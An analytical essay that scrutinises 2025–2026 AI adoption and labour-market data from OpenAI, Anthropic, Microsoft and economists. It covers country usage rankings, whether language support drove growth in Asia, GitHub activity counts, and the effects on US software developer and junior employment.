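In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that the adoption gap was closing. Its evidence was changes in countries' rankings by messages per person between the first and second quarters, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbing furthest. Rankings can't support that conclusion, because a country can move up while falling further behind the leader. For example, a country that goes from 10 messages per person to 12 overtakes one that stays at 11. If the leader goes from 100 to 110 over the same period, the gap between the first country and the leader grows from 90 to 98.

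The countries that rose in the rankings aren't all poor, either. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists the ten largest rises of the previous quarter, which include Haiti (91st to 82nd) and Tanzania (102nd to 96th), but also Japan and Austria. OpenAI noted there that the changes "reflect relative movement, not total usage", a caution missing from the August announcement. Messages per person also rise when existing users write more, and the rankings exclude business accounts, which are probably more common in rich countries.

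OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its weekly users per working-age person in each country every quarter. Those figures would include phone users and show both the gap in percentage points and relative growth. OpenAI has instead published indexed growth and rankings.

### Where people use Claude

Anthropic publishes a usage index that adjusts for population by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2% of the working-age population and 4% of the use would score 2. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

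By Anthropic's index, Singapore's use per person was 17 times India's. In Microsoft's data for the first half of 2025, the ratio was about 4. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's index reflects the amount of use rather than the number of users.

Claude also has an unusual group of users. It received only about 2% as many web visits as ChatGPT in April 2025, and OECD.AI found that Claude's visitors also tend to visit the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow, so Claude use partly reflects where software developers work. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, which analyses occupations in Anthropic's data, omitted low-income countries because it had too few observations from them.

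In January, Anthropic (2026) called global use "persistently uneven" and found that GDP per person still explained the differences well. Within the United States, use had become noticeably more even across states, and Anthropic calculated that use per person could be equal nationwide in two to five years if the trend continued. That forecast is bold for one based on a few months of data. It also covers only state averages, which could converge while rural counties stay behind.

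*Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, a critique of Anthropic's September findings, argues that income predicts Claude use poorly among middle-income countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia. These countries use Claude more than their income would suggest, and it suggests education, digital infrastructure, English proficiency and regulation as possible reasons. Income and use can still correlate strongly across all countries, because the very rich and very poor ones largely determine the overall correlation.

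## Whether better language support explains the growth in Asia

Microsoft suggests that AI models' stronger support for local languages and for "multimodal interaction" (using speech and images as well as text) was one of the key drivers of some of the fastest growth in its data. Its May edition lists the 15 economies with the highest relative growth since the first half of 2025. Twelve are in Asia, led by South Korea (43%), Thailand (36%) and Japan (34%), while the world share grew by 18%. The language explanation is plausible, but Microsoft's own country figures offer little support for it.

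Press reports by RYT9, IT之家 and Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* show that the three leaders were still growing faster than the world as a whole in the second quarter of 2026, though their growth had slowed.

| Relative growth since the previous reading | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 18.5% | 20.8% | 9.4% |
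| Thailand | 17.6% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| Japan | 14.4% | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| World | 7.9% | 9.2% | 5.6% |

Microsoft overstated how much faster generative AI use grew in Japan than worldwide. It wrote in May that Japan's gain over the past quarter was "more than three times faster than the global average". The share of working-age people using generative AI rose by 3.4 percentage points in Japan and 1.5 worldwide, so Japan's gain was 2.3 times as large, or at most 2.5 times allowing for rounding. In relative terms, Japan's share grew about twice as fast. The rapid growth is probably real, since web traffic data also show that the number of chatbot users in Japan more than doubled in a year.

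### What the language tests measure

Microsoft's evidence that models have improved comes mainly from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. For the multilingual version, MMMLU, OpenAI had professional translators put the questions into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba. A harder test, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten choices per question.

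For Japanese, Microsoft compared three OpenAI models:

| Test | Model and date | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 70% | 50% |
| MMLU | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 89% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 75% | 69% |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, August 2025 | 85% | 87% |

It would be odd for a model to do better on a translated test than on the original, so Microsoft may have swapped the last two scores. Either way, GPT-5 is about equally good in both languages.

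The timing of the improvements only partly fits Japan's growth. The largest improvement, from 50% to 80%, came before September 2024, yet Japan's AI user share was still 16.7% in the first half of 2025. Only the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 falls near the period of growth that Microsoft describes. People may have needed a year to notice that chatbots had become good at Japanese, but if the delay is that long, a rise in use soon after a new model appears is weak evidence that the model caused it.

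Microsoft also wrote that accuracy on Japanese professional exams had risen from 50.8% to over 90%. The research it cites covers licensing exams for doctors and for radiological technologists, so part of the rise may come from comparing different exams. None of these tests measures whether a chatbot can write a natural-sounding message or understand spoken Japanese, skills that probably matter more to most users.

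### Growth by language

Of the 15 fastest-growing economies, only South Korea, Japan and El Salvador mainly use a language in the 14-language test. People in the other twelve mostly speak Thai, Mongolian, Persian, Lao, Turkish, Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Vietnamese, Khmer or Russian. Models have probably improved in these languages too, since new models tend to be better in many languages, but Microsoft gave no scores for these languages.

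Growth also varied widely among the economies whose languages the test does cover. The table shows how much the AI user share grew from the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

| Language | Growth in economies where it is widely spoken |
|---|---|
| Korean | South Korea 43% |
| Japanese | Japan 34% |
| Hindi | India 24% |
| Indonesian | Indonesia 21% |
| Bengali | Bangladesh 20% |
| Spanish | El Salvador 26%, Mexico 20%, Honduras 13%, Spain 11% |
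| Arabic | Saudi Arabia 24%, Egypt 18%, Tunisia 10% |
| Portuguese | Brazil 22%, Portugal 18% |
| Swahili | Kenya 12% |

AI use in Indonesia and Bangladesh grew only slightly faster than in the world as a whole. It grew by 19% in the United States, almost as much as in either country, although users there faced no language barrier. Kenya's growth was slower than the world's, but its estimate is among the least reliable, and many Kenyans can use AI in English.

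Comparing countries that share a language gives better evidence. People in neighbouring El Salvador and Honduras have access to the same models in Spanish, but use grew twice as fast in El Salvador. Something other than language must explain the difference, such as policy, prices, schools or an error in the estimates.

A broader comparison gives a similar result. Excluding Singapore, where English is widely used, 18 economies in East, South and Southeast Asia have their own estimates. Median growth was just over 20% in the seven where the test covers a main language, and 19% in the other eleven. The comparison is crude because it doesn't account for how much the models improved in each language. Still, if better scores on this test were the main reason for Asia's growth, the difference would probably be larger.

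### South Korea after GPT-5

In January Microsoft attributed South Korea's rise to government policy, AI models that handled Korean better, and a fashion for AI-made images. In May it repeated only the language explanation, writing that the share of working-age people in the country using generative AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025 after GPT-5 came out.

Much of the growth in South Korea's use of generative AI came before GPT-5, although models' Korean did improve greatly. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft reported that the share of working-age people in South Korea using generative AI had grown by 81% since October 2024, which implies that it was about 17% then. It was 25.9% in the first half of 2025 and 30.7% in the second. About 9 of the 14 percentage points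 of growth therefore came before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Microsoft credits GPT-4o with the earlier growth, but it wrongly says that OpenAI released the model to all users in April 2025. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and gave free users limited access from the start. The model gained the ability to generate images in the spring of 2025. Pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli then spread quickly on Korean social media, and Microsoft says they introduced millions of people to AI. Turning a family photo into a cartoon requires little knowledge of Korean from the model.

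Government policy is harder to link to the growth. The measures that Microsoft lists for the second half of 2025 include a national AI committee, a law on AI and plans for more science high schools. These could matter over several years, but they are unlikely to have led many people to use a chatbot within months. Programmes that put AI into classrooms and public offices could work faster. Microsoft mentions such uses but does not give their size or timing.

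Use grew by another 6.4 points in the first quarter of 2026, after GPT-5 launched, so the model may well have helped. Estimating how much would require knowing how many Koreans would have started using AI without it. Comparing use before and after the launch can't show this, because over the same period employers introduced AI tools, companies changed their prices and free offers, and people learned about chatbots from friends. Students also use AI less during school holidays, so use varies with the time of year.

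New models also appear so often that almost any increase will come soon after one. In a chart of Japan's AI user share, Microsoft marks five OpenAI launches in 2025: GPT-4.5, image generation in GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Between the first launch and the end of March 2026, about four-fifths of days were within three months after one of these launches. The chart also plots three-month averages, which make a sudden jump look gradual and harder to match to a particular launch.

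### China after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's launch in January 2025 is better evidence that a single product can change how many people use AI. According to Misra and colleagues, the share of people using AI rose from 8% to 20% in China while staying at around 25% in the US, so a worldwide surge is an unlikely explanation. Some of the apparent new users may have switched from Doubao.

Better support for Chinese is unlikely to be the main reason for the growth, because Chinese companies already offered chatbots that worked in Chinese, including ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen. DeepSeek also attracted a lot of publicity, and its chatbot was free.

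In its January report, Microsoft emphasised price and availability. It estimated that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, where American services face restrictions or are hard to obtain. It also wrote that Chinese companies, including Huawei, had promoted DeepSeek in Africa, where its use was two to four times as high as in other regions. Belarus and Russia are on Microsoft's list of the 15 fastest-growing economies. Easier access to a free chatbot could explain some of their growth even if models had not improved in Russian.

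### The study of low-resource languages

The most direct attempt to measure the effect of language is *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. It examines whether people use AI less in countries whose main language is "low-resource", meaning that little digital text exists in that language for models to learn from.

Languages were sorted into three groups using FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. The high-resource group includes English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and the middle group includes Korean, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese. GPT-5 then picked out each country's dominant language from the country's entry in the CIA World Factbook.

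In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in the low-resource countries, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Low-resource countries also tend to be poorer, so Misra and colleagues controlled for GDP per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population. They did this mainly by giving more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource ones. If p is the probability that a country with a given income, infrastructure and age structure has a low-resource language, each comparison country gets the weight

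w = p / (1 − p)

A rich country with a p of 0.02 gets a weight of about 0.02, while a poorer one with a p of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, so the poorer country counts about 50 times as much. The weighted average estimates how many people in the low-resource countries would use AI if their languages were better supported.

| Method | Estimated gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
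| Weighted regression (main result) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with a separate outcome model | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

The main estimate is that better language support would raise the share in low-resource countries from 10.0% to 12.1%. Misra and colleagues call this a shortfall of about 20%, but that is the increase relative to the actual share of 10.0%. Relative to 12.1%, the shortfall is 17%. The controls account for roughly four-fifths of the original 11.4-point gap.

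The four estimates are similar, but two of the intervals include zero. The weighting also leaves few useful comparisons. Misra and colleagues calculate that their comparison group contains as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries.

Some of the country labels are doubtful. The appendix puts Indonesia in the low-resource group, although the main text lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language. Ghana is in the low-resource group and Nigeria is in the high-resource group, though English is the official language of both. The two countries also share one pooled estimate of AI use, so the data could not show a difference between them. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that many people are multilingual, and they report similar or larger effects when they classify countries in other ways.

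The study also doesn't control for schooling, literacy or computer ownership. Microsoft's method gives low estimates for countries with few computers, so an apparent effect of language in low-resource countries could instead reflect a shortage of computers.

Even if the estimated effect of having a low-resource language is right, it can't explain the growth in South Korea and Japan, because neither country has one. Usage in South Korea rose 11.2 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, more than five times the estimated effect.

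Misra and colleagues also tested whether the gap changed between 2024 and 2025 by comparing growth in the two groups of countries. They found a difference of 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. The share in low-resource countries rose by only 1.4 points over that time, so the test is far too imprecise to show whether better models helped. The May edition gives no clear sign that these countries have been catching up since then. Median growth up to the first quarter of 2026 was about 19% across the 20 or so low-resource economies with their own estimates, close to the world's 18%.

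### How people choose a language for AI

No study from 2026 appears to isolate the effect of language on how many people use AI. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) comes closest. It covers 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The sample included up to 250 people from each country and left out anyone with fewer than five conversations.

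In Asia and Africa, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was often larger than the estimated share of the population that knows English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally smaller. Early users everywhere were probably better educated than average and more likely to know English, but that alone wouldn't produce opposite patterns in different regions. Differences in model quality between languages could explain them. On a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, 15 models averaged 64.6% in the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in African languages.

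Daepp and Slaughter also found that people rarely used a language until models scored about 65% in it, and that use generally increased with higher scores. The sampling may exaggerate this pattern. The sample included at most 250 Copilot users per country, so Japan could supply at most 0.5% of it, while Spanish speakers could come from about 20 countries. Daepp and Slaughter don't mention correcting for this when they compare languages. The limit can't explain the result for Arabic, however, which is also spoken in many countries but appeared less than a hundredth as often as English.

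Everyone in the sample already used AI, so the study can't show how many people avoided it because chatbots handled their language badly. Better support for Korean or Thai might mainly let existing users stop writing in English, which would make AI more useful to them without raising the share of people who use it. People who know no English are the most likely to become new users.

Daepp and Slaughter say that their results are only descriptive and suggest using model launches as a natural experiment. A new model usually reaches most countries at about the same time but improves more in some languages than in others. If language matters, use should rise most where the improvement is largest:

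monthly growth in a country = its usual growth + worldwide growth that month + β × improvement in its main language

According to Microsoft's figures, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by 18 points on a language test in Japanese and 10 in English. If each point of improvement added 0.1 percentage points to growth in the AI user share, Japan would gain 0.8 percentage points more than an English-speaking country with the same usual growth. A national programme could distort the result for one country, but it would matter less in a comparison of a hundred countries over several launches. Microsoft already has the monthly usage data for this comparison, but it would also need comparable test scores for languages such as Thai, Lao and Mongolian.

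## Code output and developer jobs

Microsoft cautiously argues that AI coding tools may be raising demand for developers. Its code figures come from GitHub, the company's site for storing and sharing code, and its jobs figures come from an American household survey, so neither depends on the Windows data behind the 17.8% estimate.

### What GitHub counts

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
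|---|---|---|---|
| Git pushes | 213 million (first quarter of 2025) | 380 million (first quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| New repositories | 14.7 million (first quarter of 2025) | 21.3 million (first quarter of 2026) | 45% |
| Pull requests associated with AI agents | 83,000 (May 2025) | 2.3 million (March 2026) | About 28-fold |

A repository holds a project's files and a record of their changes. A push uploads one or more saved changes from a developer's computer to the copy on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project, which its owners can review and then merge or reject.

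Microsoft wrongly describes merged pull requests as a measure of how often people download code. It seems to have confused them with "git pull", which does download code. The May edition is also inconsistent about what it counted. The text refers to merged pull requests since June 2025, while the chart shows pull requests since May 2025, with no mention of merging. If the chart is right, the 2.3 million includes proposals that project owners rejected or never read.

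The 28-fold growth also starts from a very low base, because OpenAI and GitHub both launched agents that open pull requests in May 2025. Agent pull requests probably explain only a small part of the rise in pushes. GitHub received about 127 million pushes a month in early 2026, about 56 million more than a year earlier. If each agent pull request in March involved five pushes, that would make 11.5 million pushes, or a fifth of the increase. Much of the rest could come from developers who use AI on their own computers and upload the results under their own names. Microsoft acknowledges that its count of agent pull requests captures only a fraction of AI-assisted work.

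None of these numbers measures useful software. A push can contain a corrected comma or an entire program, and an agent that saves its work after every small step may make twenty pushes where a person would make two. Many new repositories are homework or abandoned experiments. Even a merged pull request may not have been reviewed, since someone working alone can approve whatever an agent proposes.

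The May edition does not report how much of the added code developers reviewed, kept or later had to repair. If the share of uploaded changes that stayed in use fell from 80% to 50%, for example, a 78% rise in uploads would produce only 11% more lasting changes.

The value of software output is a better but slower guide than uploads. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) estimated that US software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022. These figures mostly predate the surge on GitHub, and they depend on estimates of software prices, which are hard to make for products that keep changing. Still, they suggest that useful output has grown far more slowly than uploads.

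### When cheaper software means more developers

Microsoft argues that AI makes developers more productive, which makes software cheaper, and that customers may then buy much more of it. Whether this creates or destroys jobs depends on how much more they buy.

Suppose customers order 100 software projects a year. Each project takes one developer a year and costs $150,000, all of it the developer's salary. AI then raises each developer's output by 50%, so a project takes eight months and costs $100,000.

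| Customers' response | Projects | Total spending | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $15 million | 100 |
| Weak | 120 | $12 million | 80 |
| Moderate | 150 | $15 million | 100 |
| Strong | 180 | $18 million | 120 |

Economists call demand elastic if total spending rises when the price falls, as it does in the last row. With a constant price elasticity of ε, the number of developers changes by the factor

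new employment / old employment = g^(ε − 1)

where g is new productivity divided by old productivity, here 1.5. Employment rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The strong response in the table corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.45.

The formula assumes that customers get the entire saving. If software companies kept half of it as profit, or spent that half on AI subscriptions, the price would fall only to $125,000. With the same elasticity of 1.45, customers would order about 130 projects, which would need only 87 developers. So elastic demand isn't enough to protect jobs if prices fall much less than the labour needed per project.

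Software output has grown faster than output per developer, which Bessen cites as evidence that demand for software is elastic. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because output grows faster than output per developer whenever the number of developers rises, whatever the reason. The comparison shows that developer jobs grew, but not that lower prices caused the growth.

His historical argument is better. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, and employment grew anyway, so he sees little reason why another 50% should destroy jobs. But the earlier gains took 22 years, which gave businesses time to find new uses for software. Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) argue in *AI and Coder Employment* that, for this reason, demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run than in the short run.

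Demand can also run out. Bessen describes how textile jobs grew for more than a century as machines made cloth cheaper, until people had all the cloth they wanted and further price cuts barely raised sales. He adds that software jobs could shrink if AI could produce software without human labour, but he expects that people will still be needed in the near future to design and check products. The link between software output and developer jobs could also weaken as non-developers build their own tools with AI.

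### Checking the employment figures

Microsoft put US software developer employment at a record of about 2.2 million in 2025, up 8.5% from 2024. It also reported that developer employment in March 2026 was about 4% higher than a year earlier. The figures come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate.

The level is plausible for a household survey. Data USA's *Software developers* gives 2.02 million for 2024, and adding 8.5% makes 2.19 million. Employers report fewer developer jobs, 1.7 million in 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Part of the difference is probably that people describe their own jobs in a household survey, while employers classify jobs by their duties.

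The employer survey also shows slower growth. Copies of its results on two data sites show a 2.0% increase, from 1,654,440 developers in May 2024 (wage-950.pages.dev) to 1,687,890 in May 2025 (officeblues.pages.dev). This doesn't disprove the 8.5% figure, because each of the survey's estimates combines three years of responses, which smooths out sudden changes.

Chance is a serious problem for the March comparison. The survey has a monthly sample of 60,000 households, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*. With around 130 million households in the country, each one represents about 2,200, so the sample contains at most about 1,000 developers. A count of 1,000 has a standard error of about 3.2%, and the 95% margin for comparing two such months is roughly

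1.96 × √2 × 3.2% ≈ 9 percentage points

By a rough calculation, the 4% rise is therefore compatible with anything from a 5% fall to a 13% rise. The survey returns to many of the same households a year later, which narrows the range, but households that don't respond widen it.

The 8.5% figure is more reliable because the survey reaches more than three times as many different households over a whole year. Its margin of error, by the same rough method, is about five points, so employment very probably grew in 2025, though perhaps by only 3% or 4%.

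Crane and Soto also note that the survey has no data for October 2025 and that it adopts new population totals each January without revising earlier months, so the March 2025 and March 2026 figures are not strictly comparable. The monthly figures can also be unstable. Bessen reports 2.5 million developers in February 2026. If March 2025 was close to the 2025 average, Microsoft's 4% implies about 2.3 million in March 2026, or 200,000 fewer than Bessen's figure for the month before. Bessen may also define the occupation more broadly.

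Changes in job titles don't seem to explain the rapid growth in developer jobs that Microsoft reports for 2025. FRED's *Employed full time* shows that the number of "computer programmers", which the survey counts as a separate occupation, fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, perhaps partly because employers now call them developers. But it rose to 352,000 in 2025.

Later figures for 2026 mostly cover technology occupations as a whole, including support staff and security specialists. CompTIA, which certifies IT workers, found that employment in these occupations rose by 260,000 in April, as Channel Dive reported. It rose by another 69,000 in May, to 5.9 million, according to Georgia CEO's *Tech Hiring Lifts National Job Growth, Demonstrates Rising Demand for Tech Talent* (2026), and fell by about 26,000 in July, according to CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026). April's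 increase is more than 4% of this workforce, which looks more like survey noise than real hiring. Unemployment in these occupations fell fairly steadily, from 3.9% in March to 2.8% in July, so there is no sign of a collapse in employment.

Job advertisements for developers have also partly recovered. *Learning to Code in 2026* is published by Boot.dev, which sells programming courses and is open about its interest in good news. It uses an index from the job site Indeed that was 100 in February 2020. Software postings peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and averaged 79.4 in October 2026.

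A record number of developers doesn't show that AI increased demand, because the occupation was already growing quickly. Crane and Soto studied a broader group of coding-intensive occupations, which make up about 3.7% of US employment. Employment in this group grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by only about 1% a year afterwards. Some of that slowdown came from weaker growth in the industries where coders work. To separate this effect, they calculated how coder employment would have grown if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. Compared with that benchmark, growth still slowed by about 3 percentage points a year.

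Over three years, the slowdown would mean roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs. Crane and Soto don't attribute all of them to AI. A change in tax law made software development more expensive in 2022, and a statistical test dates the start of the slowdown to June of that year, before ChatGPT was released. The estimate also isn't statistically significant in about half of the versions that use a moderately wider or narrower definition of coders. Still, employment can grow even when AI has made demand weaker than it would otherwise have been.

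Microsoft also cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that developer jobs will grow by 10% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. The projected growth in developer jobs is about 1% a year, close to the slower pace that Crane and Soto found and far below 8.5%.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025 and have since updated it with data up to June 2026. The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could do.

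In the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in exposed jobs were therefore 19% below where they would have been if they had kept pace:

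1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

The shortfall would have been 11% without the growth in the less exposed jobs, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Most of the adjustment came from hiring fewer people rather than more people leaving.

The headline figure has risen from 13% to 16% to 19% across versions of the study, but the first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at individual firms. The simpler measure used now shows a smaller increase in the shortfall, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

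Software developers follow the same pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew 6% to 12%. The data, as described, resembles the ADP records, so this probably isn't independent confirmation.

Critics mostly accept that young workers in exposed jobs have done badly, but they dispute the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that conditions in these jobs were worsening before ChatGPT's release. Its acknowledgements mention Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which publishes the diffusion report. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find some diverging trends before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. They reply that exposed jobs had returned to about their pre-pandemic position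 by November 2022, so the later decline wasn't simply a correction.

Remote work may also explain the fall in junior hiring, because many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Lambert and Schindler found a weaker link between AI and falling junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap persists after a similar adjustment. It also persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it has continued to widen long after interest rates peaked.

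Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the gap shrinks after adjusting for how much schooling an occupation requires. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or that AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

The sample may also exaggerate the gap because it contains too many large firms and exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of model since they improved their data. They call their findings descriptive, not causal.

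Other studies are divided. Rost and Stephany list several that found little sign that junior workers were especially affected, including one that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. A study of 110 economies found that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior positions than senior ones. In Germany, the effect on workers aged 20 to 29 was negative but statistically insignificant after researchers accounted for remote work and the recession.

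*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) describes research in which firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

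The Census result makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to ADP's clients. I think a real decline in entry-level opportunities in work exposed to AI is more likely than not, at least in the United States, but it is still unclear how much of the decline AI caused.

### How total employment can rise while entry-level hiring falls

Microsoft's argument and the payroll research can both be right. In the earlier example of a strong response, customers ordered 180 projects instead of 100. Suppose AI takes over most of the simple coding that junior developers used to do, but saves experienced developers much less time.

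| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 100 | 180 |
| Experienced developers per project | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Junior developers per project | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| Experienced developers in total | 75 | 108 |
| Junior developers in total | 25 | 12 |
| All developers | 100 | 120 |

Demand is elastic and total employment grows by a fifth, yet half of the junior jobs disappear.

Young developers are also too small a group to affect total developer employment much. In the AI Index figures, employment fell 20% among developers aged 22 to 25 and rose 6% to 12% among older developers. If the younger group made up 8% of developers, total employment would have grown by about 4% to 9%.

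In December 2025, LinkedIn's hiring rate for all software engineers was 7% below its 2016 average, but the rate for entry-level engineers was 22% below, according to Boot.dev. Rost and Stephany cite a study that found that advertisements for junior software jobs fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and that employers asked for more experience and stronger problem-solving skills in the junior advertisements that remained.

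In their own experiment, they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly described the work as standardised or complex. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee when the work was complex. In a separate question, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for juniors. These are intentions in a survey, and the firms weren't only software companies. But the expected drop in experienced hires gives a reason not to assume that senior jobs will keep growing.

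Fewer junior jobs now could also mean fewer experienced developers later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers over the next decade, of which only about 18,500 would be net new jobs. The rest, roughly five in six, would come from people leaving, and many will require experience that developers have traditionally gained in junior jobs.
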